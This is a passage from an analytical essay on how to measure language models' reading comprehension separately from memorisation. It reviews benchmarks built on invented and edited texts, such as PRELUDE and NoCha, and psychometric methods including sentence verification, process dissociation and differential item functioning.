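An evaluator can be most certain that a model has never seen a text if the text was written for the test. For *RepLiQA* (2024), Monteiro and colleagues had people write documents about imaginary people, places and events, with questions that can be answered only from the document. They first released only one of the collection's five parts, so that unseen material would remain for later tests. *NeoQA* (2025), by Glockner and colleagues, uses generated news articles about a fictional series of events. Some of its questions come with articles that lack a necessary fact, and models often used shortcuts to answer them instead of detecting that the fact was missing.

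Researchers can also train a model on invented documents and see exactly what it learns, which is impossible with real books. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write about each as news, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions and tried to answer them with and without the documents. The researchers used only the questions it could not answer without the documents. They then trained several small models further on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

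Before this training, the models could almost never produce the last 50 tokens of a document exactly. After enough repetition, the strongest models could do this for every document they had trained on, but still almost never for the ones held back. This confirms that the documents were new to the models and that exact recall came from training on them.

Memory for facts followed a different pattern. Models trained on structured lists of the invented facts soon memorised the lists but improved least at answering questions. Training on the varied documents helped more. There were far fewer lists than documents, so the difference may come from the amount of text as well as its variety, but the result fits the earlier finding that models can recall a novel's contents without recalling its wording. If it also holds for ordinary training, a novel that many people have described in their own words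 may be more familiar to a model in a reading test than one that appears in the training data as many identical copies.

The most troubling result for anyone who relies on invented documents comes from a version of the experiment in which the researchers left out a third of the events. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four-option questions about both the included and the omitted events, without showing it the documents.

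| Events | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about, so very little of the gain can be memory of particular facts. Poor answer options explain part of it. A stray option, "Western and Eastern", appeared in nearly a third of the questions, and the model learned to stop choosing it, which accounts for over a quarter of the questions it learned to answer in each group. The researchers found no simple explanation for the rest, such as shared names or words, and attribute it to general patterns in the documents.

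These patterns matter because the same model wrote all the documents. A developer who trains on one published batch of an invented test may raise a model's score on later batches from the same source, even if those batches never leaked. Releasing a test in stages would then give less protection than it appears to. People wrote the RepLiQA documents, and their writing varies more than a model's, which should reduce the problem, but ruling it out would take a similar experiment.

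### What an unseen text does not rule out

If a model correctly answers questions about a text that was not in its training data, it did not get the answers by remembering that text. It may still have relied on knowledge of the subject or of how similar texts usually go. In many romances, for example, two people who dislike each other in the first chapter are a couple in the last, so a model could guess that they end up together without reading the book. A new passage in the style of a known author, such as Cormac McCarthy, can be guessable in the same way.

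NoCha gives some indirect evidence that background knowledge helps. The six commercial models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on fantasy and other speculative fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can use what they know about the real world when a novel is set in it, but have to learn about an invented world from the text. Length does not explain the whole pattern, because the historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones. The gap could also come from the questions, since it may be easier to write difficult claims about a complicated fantasy world.

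The no-passage condition is easier to interpret on an unseen novel than on a famous book. The model has nothing to recall, so its score measures only guessing and general knowledge. Evaluators should therefore run this condition on new texts too, even though they have no reason to suspect memorisation.

A lower score on unseen texts than on famous ones is hard to interpret. On NoCha, GPT-4o got 73.3% of the pairs right for *The Great Gatsby* and 55.3% for the recent books. *Gatsby* was the only classic in the test short enough for it to process. Recall could explain the gap, but so could length, since *Gatsby* is only half as long as the average book in the test. The *Gatsby* score is also based on only 15 pairs, of which GPT-4o got 11 right. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 92%.

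To make such a gap informative, evaluators would have to match the two sets before testing. They could pair each famous novel with a new one of similar length, genre and difficulty, ideally by the same author, and have the same people write the same kinds of question about both. This would be fairly easy for *Brooklyn* and *Long Island*, except that knowing the first book could help a model answer questions about the second. It would be harder for *Moby-Dick*, because Melville is dead and a modern novel about whaling would differ in style as well as in familiarity.

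## Asking new questions about a familiar text

An evaluator who wants to keep using *Moby-Dick* can write new questions about it. For example, a question might state that Ahab first hunted whales at thirty and ask whether this fits the book. It doesn't, because near the end Ahab remembers striking his first whale at eighteen. No study guide is likely to contain this question, so a model can't repeat a stored answer. But a model that remembers Ahab's speech can still work out the answer without the book.

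### Old sentences and new sentences

Long before language models existed, reading researchers found a way to make new questions from any text. In *A Sentence Verification Technique for Measuring Reading Comprehension* (Royer, Hastings and Hook, 1979), children read a 12-sentence passage twice, then marked 16 test sentences as "old" or "new" without looking back. A sentence counted as old if it meant the same as a sentence in the passage, even if the wording was different.

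The table shows the four types of test sentence, with examples at third-grade level. The last two columns give the results that Royer and colleagues expected from two kinds of weak reader.

| Type | Example | Right answer | Reader who only matches words | Reader who relies on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One drift was piled against the garage door. | Old | Right | Right |
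| Paraphrase | One mound blocked the entrance to the garage. | Old | Wrong | Right |
| Meaning change | One drift was piled against the cellar door. | New | Wrong | Wrong |
| Unrelated | If it kept snowing the schools would be closed next week. | New | Right | Wrong |

If the four types are equally common, either shortcut scores 50%, the same as guessing. The pattern of errors also hints at how someone reads. Fifth-graders reading at their own level correctly judged 89% of the original sentences and 90% of the unrelated ones, but only 73% of the meaning changes and 54% of the paraphrases. They seem to have relied on matching words.

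Some children say "old" more readily than others, so Royer and colleagues also used a score called *d*′, which separates this habit from the ability to tell the sentences apart:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the proportion of old sentences that a child calls old, *F* is the proportion of new sentences that the child calls old, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. A child with *H* = .84 and *F* = .16 has a *d*′ of 2.0. A less cautious child with *H* = .93 and *F* = .31 gets fewer sentences right overall (81% against 84%) but has the same *d*′. A child who guesses has a *d*′ of 0.

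The technique is still in use. Froud, Levinson and colleagues (2024) adapted it in *Middle-schoolers’ reading and lexical-semantic processing depth* to check how well children of about eleven understood passages on paper and on screen.

The technique would be a weak test of a language model, though. The passage normally stays in the prompt, so a model can find "garage" there and reject "cellar" without understanding either sentence. If the passage is famous, the model might even spot the changed word from memory. The technique also deliberately avoids inference. Royer and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it reduces the influence of general knowledge, but testing whether a reader can connect distant parts of a novel takes a different kind of question.

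### Invented prequels

Yu and colleagues designed PRELUDE to require such connections. Each item is an invented prequel, a short claim about what a supporting character did before the book begins. The model must decide whether the claim is consistent with the book.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote the prequels, which cover about 40 characters in 13 books, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*, *Rebecca* and the Chinese classic *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Yu and colleagues told the models not to contradict the books but did not give them the texts. Each point in a model's outline became one item, 795 in total.

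Four annotators then labelled the items, spending about ten minutes on each. They worked on books they had read several times and looked for contradictions in the text. They had to ignore adaptations and real history, assume that nothing happened between the prequel and the start of the book, and believe what characters say unless they are later shown to be lying. Despite the instruction to the models, 361 of the prequels (45%) contradicted the books.

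The annotators used five labels. These examples come from their guidelines, and some involve books outside the test.

| Label | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a detail | Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, was born in London. (The book says Cambridge.) | 94 |
| Makes the plot or a character unreasonable | Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, studied Indian medicine in Goa. (He never shows any medical expertise.) | 267, including the next row |
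| Clashes with the book's style | A general in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* learned magic that let him march faster. (The book is largely realistic.) | |
| Consistent and fills a gap | Sirius Black, from the Harry Potter books, spent time with Muggles to annoy his parents. | 270 |
| Consistent but a side story | Faria entered university at 12 and deciphered an alchemist's manuscript. | 164 |

The two claims about Faria show how much judgement the labels can require. Both give him an accomplishment that the novel never mentions, but one counts as a contradiction and the other doesn't. After training, the annotators' agreement was .78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One dispute they found hard to settle was whether a monk in a martial-arts novel could plausibly be 120 years old.

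Yu and colleagues report that 88% of the items require evidence from several parts of a book. This is exactly the share of items that aren't labelled as contradicting a single detail (701 of 795), so the figure seems to follow from the labels. A careful reader needs to know the whole book to be sure that a prequel is consistent, but a model can answer "consistent" because it found no contradiction, or without checking for one.

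### Scores with and without the books

Three people who had not labelled any items answered 100 of them, all about books they knew. Yu and colleagues gave the same 100 items to language models, either with no text or with 40 extracts that a search program had selected from the book. For some of the best systems, they also checked by hand whether the reasoning behind right answers was correct.

| | Average F1 | Answer right | Answer and reasoning right |
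|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no text | 64.3 | 68.7% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracts | 55.8 | 63.3% | |
| DeepSeek-R1, no text | 65.0 | 65.0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1, extracts | 59.1 | 66.0% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B, no text | 57.4 | 57.7% | |
| Qwen3-235B, extracts | 63.1 | 64.0% | 45% |
| OpenAI Deep Research, web search | 62.5 | 63% | 51% |
| People | 81.7 | 82% | 79% |

The model scores are averages over three runs, except those for Deep Research. The check on reasoning used each model's most accurate run. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the table is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

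F1 is a score for each label that penalises a system for overusing the other one. When there are only two labels, it is

F1 = 2*r* / (2*r* + *e*)

where *r* is the number of right answers with that label and *e* is the total number of wrong answers. Yu and colleagues average the F1 for "consistent" and the F1 for "contradict". Working backwards from their figures, Gemini without any text correctly accepted about 17 consistent prequels, correctly rejected about 52 contradictory ones and made 31 mistakes. That gives an F1 of 34/65 = .52 for "consistent" and 104/135 = .77 for "contradict".

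With the extracts, Gemini still rejected about 52 of the contradictory prequels but correctly accepted only 11 of the consistent ones, while people accepted about 35. The extracts lowered Gemini's score mainly by making it reject consistent prequels. Yu and colleagues saw the same fault in an item about Murong Bo, a character whose mother urges him to restore their dynasty. A model with extracts rejected the prequel because the father seemed to be responsible for his education, but a flashback in the novel shows the mother training him harshly for this purpose.

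The same arithmetic, applied to all the systems, implies that roughly 54 to 62 of the 100 prequels were contradictory, so a program that always answered "contradict" would be right about that often. Gemini's 68.7% is not far above that range, and a seven-point difference on 100 items could easily be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues conclude that models reason poorly over long texts, and suggest that stronger models may have learned to rely on memory and ignore the text they are given. But no model in the study read a whole book. The extracts came to about 20,000 tokens, about 5% of the average book's 408,000. If the search program missed the relevant scene, even a perfect reader could fail. GPT-4o did best with about 20,000 tokens and worse with more, which suggests that adding extracts would not have helped that model. This result doesn't show how a stronger model would do with the complete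 book in order.

### Remembering the plot

Because the prequels are new, a model can't have seen the correct labels in training. Deep Research, which could search the web, did no better than the best models that couldn't, so published commentary evidently doesn't settle most of the items. The design therefore seems to prevent item contamination, at least until the questions spread online. However, a model can still check a prequel against what it remembers of the plot.

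Yu and colleagues compared the effect of memory on PRELUDE and on the public part of NoCha, whose claims restate events from four classics. Without the books, GPT-4o closed 64% of the gap between chance and human accuracy on NoCha, but only 19% on a sample from PRELUDE (56% right, where chance is 50% and people get 82%). Memory evidently helped much less with the prequels. But even with extracts from the books, GPT-4o's best score on that sample was only 61%. A low score without the book can mean that a question depends on the book, or that it is too hard for the model even with the book.

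Some of the models' success without the books probably comes from remembered plots. Six of the eight models scored higher on the four books that are out of copyright than on the whole collection, though both Gemini models scored lower. Cues in the wording are a less likely source. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 695 labelled prequels without the books, its accuracy on the other 100 did not improve (53.3%, compared with 55.7% before). But 695 examples may have been too few, since the models that learned to exploit the writers' habits in earlier no-passage studies were trained on thousands of questions.

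Using models to write the items also carries a risk. GPT-4o wrote its prequels from memory, so some contradict a book only because it recalled the book wrongly, and it might later accept those contradictions for the same reason. Without the books, GPT-4o scored slightly lower on its own prequels than on DeepSeek-R1's (55.1 against 58.8), although most other models scored higher on GPT-4o's. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, did better on its own. Yu and colleagues see no general bias in these results, but two models are too few to rule one out.

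The human score of 82% comes from three people who already knew the books. They could look for evidence in the text, but they knew the plot and where to look. Yu and colleagues attribute many of their mistakes to tiredness or lapses of memory. Deng, Lee and colleagues argue in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) that people who judge statements about a book from memory can check only its surface. The human score shows that people who know a book can answer most of the questions, but it doesn't show how well someone would do after a first reading, which is what a model's score with the text is supposed to measure.

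*ArcANE* (2026) tests chatbots that play characters from novels by placing those characters in new situations. A language model invents a situation that could have occurred in the novel's world, with instructions not to reproduce any actual scene, and writes how the character would respond at each stage of the story. The chatbot is even less likely to have memorized an answer, but the book no longer determines the right one. The expected responses depend on how well the model that wrote them understood the character.

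### Grading the reasons

Many answers on a two-option test are right by luck, and grading the reasoning reveals some of them. On PRELUDE, nearly 40% of Gemini's right answers came with faulty reasoning, compared with about 4% of people's.

In one case, a model correctly rejected a prequel about Taishi Ci, a warrior in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. In the prequel, the young Taishi Ci rescues Wu Anguo, an officer from Beihai, who thanks him with a copy of a famous book on strategy. The model's stated reason was that Wu Anguo appears only in a battle at Hulao Pass and so could not have served in Beihai. This is a plain misunderstanding of the story, since he fights in that battle for the army of Beihai. The annotators had rejected the prequel because both men are fighters who never show any interest in strategy. A reader might find that reason debatable, since a person can be given a book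 on a subject that doesn't interest him.

Gemini's answer and reasoning were both right for 43 of the 100 items. It answered about 26 of the other 57 correctly, or 45%, which is close to what coin tosses would produce. People failed to get both right on 21 items, and answered only 3 of those correctly. Luck could explain Gemini's correct answers on its 57 items, so there is no need to suppose that it understood more than it put into words.

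A correct reason shows that a model can produce the relevant facts and connect them to the question. It is weaker evidence that this connection led to the answer. The examples in PRELUDE's prompts put the reasoning before the answer, so the reasoning could have influenced the answer. But a model may favour one answer from the start and then write a reason to fit it.

An evaluator could test whether the passage a model cites determined its answer by editing that passage. Suppose a model rejects the claim that Ahab began whaling at thirty and cites the speech in which he says he was eighteen. The evaluator could change "eighteen" to "thirty" in the supplied text, adjust any other passage that gives his age, and ask again. If the model now accepts the claim, the speech probably did determine its answer. If it still rejects the claim, either the stated reason was not the real one or the model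 was relying on its memory of the original speech. Yu and colleagues did not run such a test.

Grading the reasons doesn't separate reading from recall either. Gemini gave its 43 correct reasons without any text, so the facts in them must have come from its training. DeepSeek-R1 scored 47% for reasoning both with and without extracts. A well-argued answer about a famous book may therefore come from memory and reasoning, without any reading.

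Asking for a quotation as evidence helps a little, because a program can check whether the words appear in the supplied text. But a model that has memorised a passage can quote it without using that text. To detect this, an evaluator could make small, harmless changes to the wording throughout the book, such as "start" for "begin". A model that quotes the altered wording must have taken it from the prompt, while one that quotes the original wording is probably using its memory. Even a correct quotation from the prompt might only show that the model can find a matching sentence, so someone still has to judge whether it supports the answer.

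Evaluators can also check answers for specific details. Deng and colleagues divided recent novels into sections of about 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o list each section's central theme, supporting ideas and specific facts. They then gave models a whole novel, asked questions about particular sections and measured how much of each list the answers contained. The models had most trouble with the specific facts. Plot summaries and study guides for famous books leave out most such facts, so a model that has learned a book from them should do well on themes and badly on details. Careless reading can produce the same pattern, so the evaluator would also need to test how many details the model can supply without the book.

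### Biblical echoes in Cormac McCarthy

Critics have spent fifty years finding echoes of the Bible in the novels of the American writer Cormac McCarthy. A language model that points one out may have detected it in the passage or may be repeating a critic. Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, faced this problem after using several models to search all twelve novels. The search found 296 echoes in the wording, of which 234 did not appear in the scholarship Cameron had consulted.

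To cross-check the main search, which worked on short passages, Cameron also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each whole novel with about half of the Bible. These prompts were 500,000 to 650,000 tokens long, longer than an average PRELUDE book, so supplying complete novels is now practical. But a model given both texts can still recall what critics have written about them.

Cameron gave 13 short passages to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, once each, and asked for any literary or biblical allusions without naming McCarthy or supplying the Bible. Three passages contained echoes that critics had documented, and three contained echoes that only the search had found. The other seven were imitations of McCarthy's style that a different language model had just written, four with a planted biblical echo and three without one.

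The table counts a hesitant identification as half a point. It uses the results for individual passages, which give slightly higher totals for the undocumented echoes than Cameron's summary does.

| Passages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented echo (3) | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Undocumented echo (3) | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Newly written, with an echo (4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
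| Newly written, no echo (3) | No false alarms | One hesitant false alarm | No false alarms |

The passages were only minutes old, so no critic could have discussed them, and the models must have found the planted echoes without recalling scholarship. The passages without echoes serve the same purpose as the unrelated sentences in Royer and colleagues' technique. They show that the models were not claiming a biblical source for every passage that sounded like McCarthy.

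The models had to recognise words in the new passage as a version of something they had met in training, so the task combines reading with recall of the Bible. It may not demand much reading, because the planted echoes came from some of the best-known verses, including the one about there being nothing new under the sun, and a model could identify those by matching a phrase. One passage gave sparrows the numbered hairs that belong to people in the Gospel of Matthew. GPT-5 noticed the switch, and Claude described the result as an ironic inversion, which suggests that they did more than match phrases. An evaluator could remove the need for biblical knowledge by writing both the source and the passage that echoes it, and putting both in the prompt.

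Cameron also takes the order of the scores as evidence that the models were not repeating critics. If they had been, they should have done best on the documented echoes and worst on the new ones, but the reverse happened. Cameron gives particular weight to a passage from *The Road* in which "the clocks stopped at 1:17", which critics have linked to Revelation 1:17. GPT-5 and Claude missed the connection, and Gemini mentioned it only hesitantly.

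This comparison is less convincing than the success on the new passages, because the echoes varied in difficulty. A time on a clock is a far more obscure clue than a nearly verbatim verse. A model may also have read the criticism without being able to recall it from such a short extract. Cameron also acknowledges possibly having missed criticism that mentions some of the undocumented echoes.

Even if models can find an echo without help from critics, they may still have drawn on criticism when they read the real novels. The experiment shows that the 234 new findings can be explained without recall of scholarship, but it can't show how the models arrived at any one of them.

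The sample is also very small. Four right answers out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%, and three passages without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 70%. The combined score of 12 out of 12 is weaker evidence than the same score on 12 different passages, because all three models saw the same four passages and would all benefit if those happened to be easy. Cameron suggests using 30 to 50 passages of each type. With 40 different passages and no misses, the lowest plausible success rate for a single model would rise from 40% to about 91%.

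## Combining the designs into one estimate of comprehension

Suppose a model has the text of *Moby-Dick* in its prompt and answers 95% of a set of four-option questions correctly. It may have recalled some of the answers, worked out others from the text and guessed the rest. One score can't show how many came from each source, and adding a second test usually doesn't separate them fully. A score on the same questions without the passage still combines recall with guessing. A lower score on a fictitious counterpart may only mean that the counterpart is harder to read. If a model's answer doesn't reflect an edited fact, the model may have missed the edit, or it may have processed the edit and still given the original answer.

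Tests of memorisation can disagree widely, so they can't simply supply the missing number. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes two such tests on the same 513 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. A search for the wording of the questions flagged 13.8% of them as contaminated. The other test, which checked whether six models could reconstruct hidden parts of the questions, flagged 72.5% on average. The methods agreed on which groups of subjects were worst affected, but they would lead to very different corrections of a model's score.

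### Four scores instead of one

In a crossed design, the model answers questions about the real text and about its fictitious counterpart, each with and without the passage. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Without the passage | With the passage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| Fictitious counterpart | 25% | 90% | 65 points |

By subtraction, reading appears to add 25 points on the real text and 65 on the counterpart, although the model does almost equally well on both when it has the passage. The model could answer 70% of the real questions without the passage, so reading could add at most 30 points. Subtraction leaves out every question that the model could answer from the text but could also answer from memory.

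Comparing the two scores obtained with the passage is misleading in the other direction. The five-point gap makes memory look unimportant, but it is small because the model can answer most questions from the passage, so memory rarely adds a correct answer. A model with the same memory but weaker comprehension might score 82% on the real text and 55% on the counterpart, a gap of 27 points.

Few published tests include all four conditions. In MemoReason, Tighidet and colleagues always supplied the document. SynthWorlds included all four conditions, but even its documents with real names were newly written.

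### Recall, reading and guessing

A simple model turns the four scores into estimates. Let *r* be the probability that the model recalls the answer, and *c* the probability that it can work out the answer from the passage. If both fail, it guesses among four options. The expected scores are

without the passage = *r* + (1 − *r*)/4

with the passage = *r* + (1 − *r*)[*c* + (1 − *c*)/4]

For the real text, the first equation gives *r* = (.70 − .25)/.75 = .60. Substituting this into the second equation gives .95 = .60 + .40 × .875, so *c* = (.875 − .25)/.75 = .83. For the counterpart, *r* is 0 and *c* is (.90 − .25)/.75 = .87. The two estimates of *c* are now close, as they should be when one model reads two versions of the same text.

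There is a quicker way to calculate *c*:

*c* = 1 − (error rate with the passage / error rate without it)

This is 1 − .05/.30 = .83 for the real text and 1 − .10/.75 = .87 for the counterpart. *c* is the proportion of errors that disappears when the model gets the passage. The chance level has dropped out of the formula, so *c* doesn't depend on whether the 70% came from recall, general knowledge or cues in the options.

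The model's score on the counterpart without the passage does affect *r*, the estimate of recall. If that score had been 40%, some questions would evidently be answerable without any memory of the text. The evaluator could then compare the error rates on the two versions, and *r* would be 1 − .30/.60 = .50 instead of .60.

The estimate for a familiar text is also less precise. With 100 questions, the model makes only 5 errors on the real text with the passage and 30 without it. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, those counts are compatible with a *c* from about .59 to .93. The counterpart's 10 and 75 errors give a narrower range, from .76 to .93. An evaluator would need at least several hundred questions, and probably thousands, to tell .83 from .87.

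### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that recall is always correct. Suppose instead that the language model recalls an answer to 60% of the questions, that a tenth of those answers are wrong, and that it gives the recalled answer even when the passage contradicts it. If it reads successfully 83% of the time when it relies on the text, its scores would be 64% and 89%, and the formula would give a *c* of .69 instead of .83.

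Another assumption is that recall and reading are independent, so that the questions a model can answer from memory are no easier to answer from the passage than the rest. This is doubtful for novels, because summaries repeat the main events and the book usually describes them at length. Suppose half the questions are about main events, and the model recalls the answers 90% of the time and always finds them in the text. The other half are about details, and it recalls those answers 30% of the time and finds them 81% of the time. Its scores would again be 70% and 95%, giving an estimated *c* of .83, but the true average of *c* is just over .90. The estimate is too low because most of the questions the model can't answer from memory are hard ones.

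The passage may also improve recall because, as Karpinska and colleagues warned, a model may recognise a plot it can't produce unaided. If the passage increased *r* from .60 to .80, a score of 95% would imply a *c* of only .67.

None of these problems affects the counterpart if the model can't recall anything about it. That makes .87 the better estimate, provided the invented names don't make the text harder to read and the model doesn't recognise the story. The agreement between .87 and .83 is encouraging but doesn't prove the assumptions hold, since two errors can cancel out.

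The crossed design allows a direct check on independence. The evaluator can divide the questions by whether the model answered them correctly without the real passage, then compare the model's scores on the matching counterpart questions with the passage supplied. If recall and reading are independent, the scores for the two groups should be about the same. In the example with main events and details, they would differ, at about 95% and 88%.

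### Jacoby's process dissociation

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with human memory. A person may recognise a word because they consciously recollect seeing it or because it merely feels familiar. In 1991 Larry Jacoby proposed a method for separating the two. His method, process dissociation, compares a condition where both kinds of memory lead to the same response with one where they lead to opposite responses.

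*Response Bias and the Process-Dissociation Procedure* (Yonelinas and Jacoby, 1996) describes the original experiment. People read one list of words and heard another. In the inclusion condition, they had to accept any word from either list. In the exclusion condition, they had to accept only words they had heard, so accepting a word they had read suggested that they found it familiar but didn't recollect reading it.

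If *R* is the probability of recollection and *A* the probability that familiarity alone would lead someone to accept the word, the equations, as given by Hirshman (1998), in *On the logic of testing the independence assumption in the process-dissociation procedure*, are

inclusion: *I* = *R* + *A* − *RA*

exclusion: *E* = *A*(1 − *R*)

which give

*R* = *I* − *E*

*A* = *E*/(1 − *R*)

If people accept 80% of the words they read in the inclusion condition and 30% in the exclusion condition, *R* is .50 and *A* is .60.

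In a reading test, reading would replace recollection and stored knowledge would replace familiarity. The unedited passage is the inclusion condition, because reading and memory both lead to the original answer. A passage with an edited fact is the exclusion condition, because only memory or a guess leads to the original answer. *I* and *E* are the rates at which the model gives the original answer in the inclusion and exclusion conditions.

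In the invented example, the model fails to read the answer 17% of the time. In 70% of those cases, it gives the original answer through recall or guessing, so *E* is about .12. Subtracting this from .95 gives .83 for reading, the same as before. Dividing it by .17 gives about .70 for memory and guessing, which matches the score without the passage. An evaluator who ran both tests could check one against the other. A large disagreement would mean that an assumption had failed, perhaps because the model noticed the edit and rejected it.

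Published results on edited scientific papers allow a calculation of this kind. Before extra training, the small model Qwen3-4B gave the original answer for 49.0% of questions on the original papers and kept it after the edit for about 9.8%, which gives estimates of .39 for reading and .16 for memory. After training, the figures were 52.4% and 18.8%, which give .34 for reading and .28 for memory. On this account, accuracy on the original papers rose because the model relied more on its prior preferences, even though its reading got worse. The calculation is approximate because the published count covers only questions that the model had answered correctly on the original papers. The memory estimate also includes lucky guesses.

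No published study appears to use process dissociation to separate recall from reading in language models. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) uses it to study people instead. Participants judged ten dilemmas in which avoiding harm conflicted with achieving the best outcome and ten in which both principles favoured the same choice. Comparing the two sets gave a separate estimate of how strongly each principle influenced participants' judgments.

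### The dispute over independence

Process dissociation also assumes that its two processes are independent, which has been its most controversial feature. Balota (2026) reviews the dispute in *Attention, memory and consciousness*. Curran and Hintzman found that estimates of recollection and familiarity were correlated, and that giving people longer to study words raised the estimate of recollection but, surprisingly, lowered the estimate of familiarity. A positive relationship between the two processes could make familiarity falsely appear to drop in this way.

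Jacoby blamed the instructions, arguing that people were completing word fragments with the first word that came to mind and then checking whether they recognised it. When he discouraged this strategy, the results fitted the independence assumption. In 20 studies that he and his colleagues reviewed, factors such as ageing and divided attention changed recollection by .24 on average and familiarity by only .002.

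Hirshman argued that even such stable estimates do not establish independence. For example, people who are good at remembering which list a word came from will accept more words in the inclusion condition and fewer in the exclusion condition, which alone can keep *A* roughly constant. Allowing for dependence also adds a third unknown, and two scores can't determine three unknowns. Hirshman recommended collecting enough data to fit models with and without dependence and compare their fit. This is fairly practical with language models, since an evaluator can run hundreds of questions in every condition and compare the results question by question.

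Guessing complicates the method further. Yonelinas and Jacoby discuss a version by Buchner and colleagues that adds guessing and has the same form as the model of recall, reading and guessing. They found that it gave distorted estimates on their data, and they preferred a model in which familiarity varies in strength. But they thought it best to avoid differences in guessing between conditions where possible. For a reading test, that means using the same answer options for the original and edited passages.

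### Is a question easier because the text is familiar?

Test makers have another method for finding questions that favour one group, which is to check for differential item functioning. A question shows this if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. The comparison must hold ability constant because a stronger group will do better on most questions.

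Suppose that many models score about 70% on texts they have never seen, and that some of them trained on *Moby-Dick* while others did not. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second know how Ahab lost his leg, the odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so familiarity has multiplied the odds by six. A common way to test for this across all levels of ability is logistic regression:

log odds of a right answer = *a* + *b* × ability + *d* × familiarity

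where familiarity is 1 for models that trained on the text and 0 for the rest. If *d* is zero, familiarity makes no difference at equal ability. In the example, *d* is the natural logarithm of 6, or about 1.8. The measure of ability has to come from unfamiliar texts, or it will already include the advantage that the test is meant to detect.

Researchers have used this approach on language models, but apparently only for leaked questions, not familiar passages. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first grouped models by whether their training ended before or after a benchmark came out. In one set of 12 models, none was old enough to serve as a comparison for 9 of the 11 benchmarks. In a set of 69, only a few old, weak models were suitable. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, the estimated effect was +1.72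 by one method of averaging and −0.78 by another. Comparison models would also be hard to find for *Moby-Dick*, since practically every capable model has probably been trained on it.

Xiao and Cheng compared each model's score on the original questions with its score on paraphrases. Paraphrasing can change how hard a question is. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short description, even models with no deliberate contamination scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. To correct for this, they subtracted the gap for an uncontaminated model from the gap for the model they were studying. The corrected gap averaged 18.7 points for models deliberately trained on the test questions and −1.2 points for two models trained only on legitimate practice material.

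An evaluator could make the same correction for fictitious counterparts, using a small model trained without the real text. The correction might not be exact for a larger model, which may handle unfamiliar names better.

Xiao and Cheng also ranked 47 public models, all from 2024 or earlier, on the original and paraphrased questions. The rankings correlated at .997, and they found convincing signs that contamination had favoured a particular model in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark. Contamination can therefore raise scores without changing which model comes first. This is reassuring for ranking models, but it doesn't show how well any of them comprehends a text. The method can't detect an advantage all the models share, and familiarity with *Moby-Dick* is probably one.

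### From a score to a claim

Whether a shared advantage matters depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. The test theorist Michael Kane proposed that test makers write out the reasoning that leads from a score to a conclusion, then look for evidence for each step, especially the weakest. For a score of 95% on *Moby-Dick*, the steps might be these:

- The marking is right, so the model really did answer 95% of the questions correctly.
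- It would do about as well on other questions about the book.
- It would do about as well on texts it has never seen.
- It is good enough to summarise legal contracts for a law firm.

Familiarity does little to weaken the first two steps of the argument, because a model that remembers *Moby-Dick* well can answer new questions about it. The argument fails at the third step. Asking more questions about the book would make the score more precise but would not fix that failure.

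Reviews of AI benchmarks have found that their makers often leave such reasoning incomplete. In 2025, Bean and colleagues examined 445 language model benchmarks and found common weaknesses in how their makers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored answers. That year, Salaudeen and colleagues proposed a framework in which evaluators start with the claim they want to make and then work out what evidence would support it. Both papers apply Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 approach to AI.

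*PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHMarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2025) compares how benchmarks and educational tests are made. Educational test makers define the ability they want to measure, have experts write questions, try the questions on a representative sample and discard those that work badly. Benchmark makers often skip some of these steps. GSM8K is meant to cover school mathematics, but its makers didn't tie it to a curriculum or specify a grade, and Fang and colleagues note that it omits subjects such as geometry. Human scores are also hard to interpret when they come from a few easily recruited volunteers, such as the six university students who were the comparison group for another mathematics benchmark.

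### Do human results apply to models?

An established school test would solve some of these problems because it comes with statistics from thousands of students, but a question that is hard for students may be easy for a model. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 freely available models on 549 questions from the American NAEP tests of reading, history and economics, and on 504 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. For each question, they compared the proportion of students who answered correctly with the probability that a model gave to the right answer.

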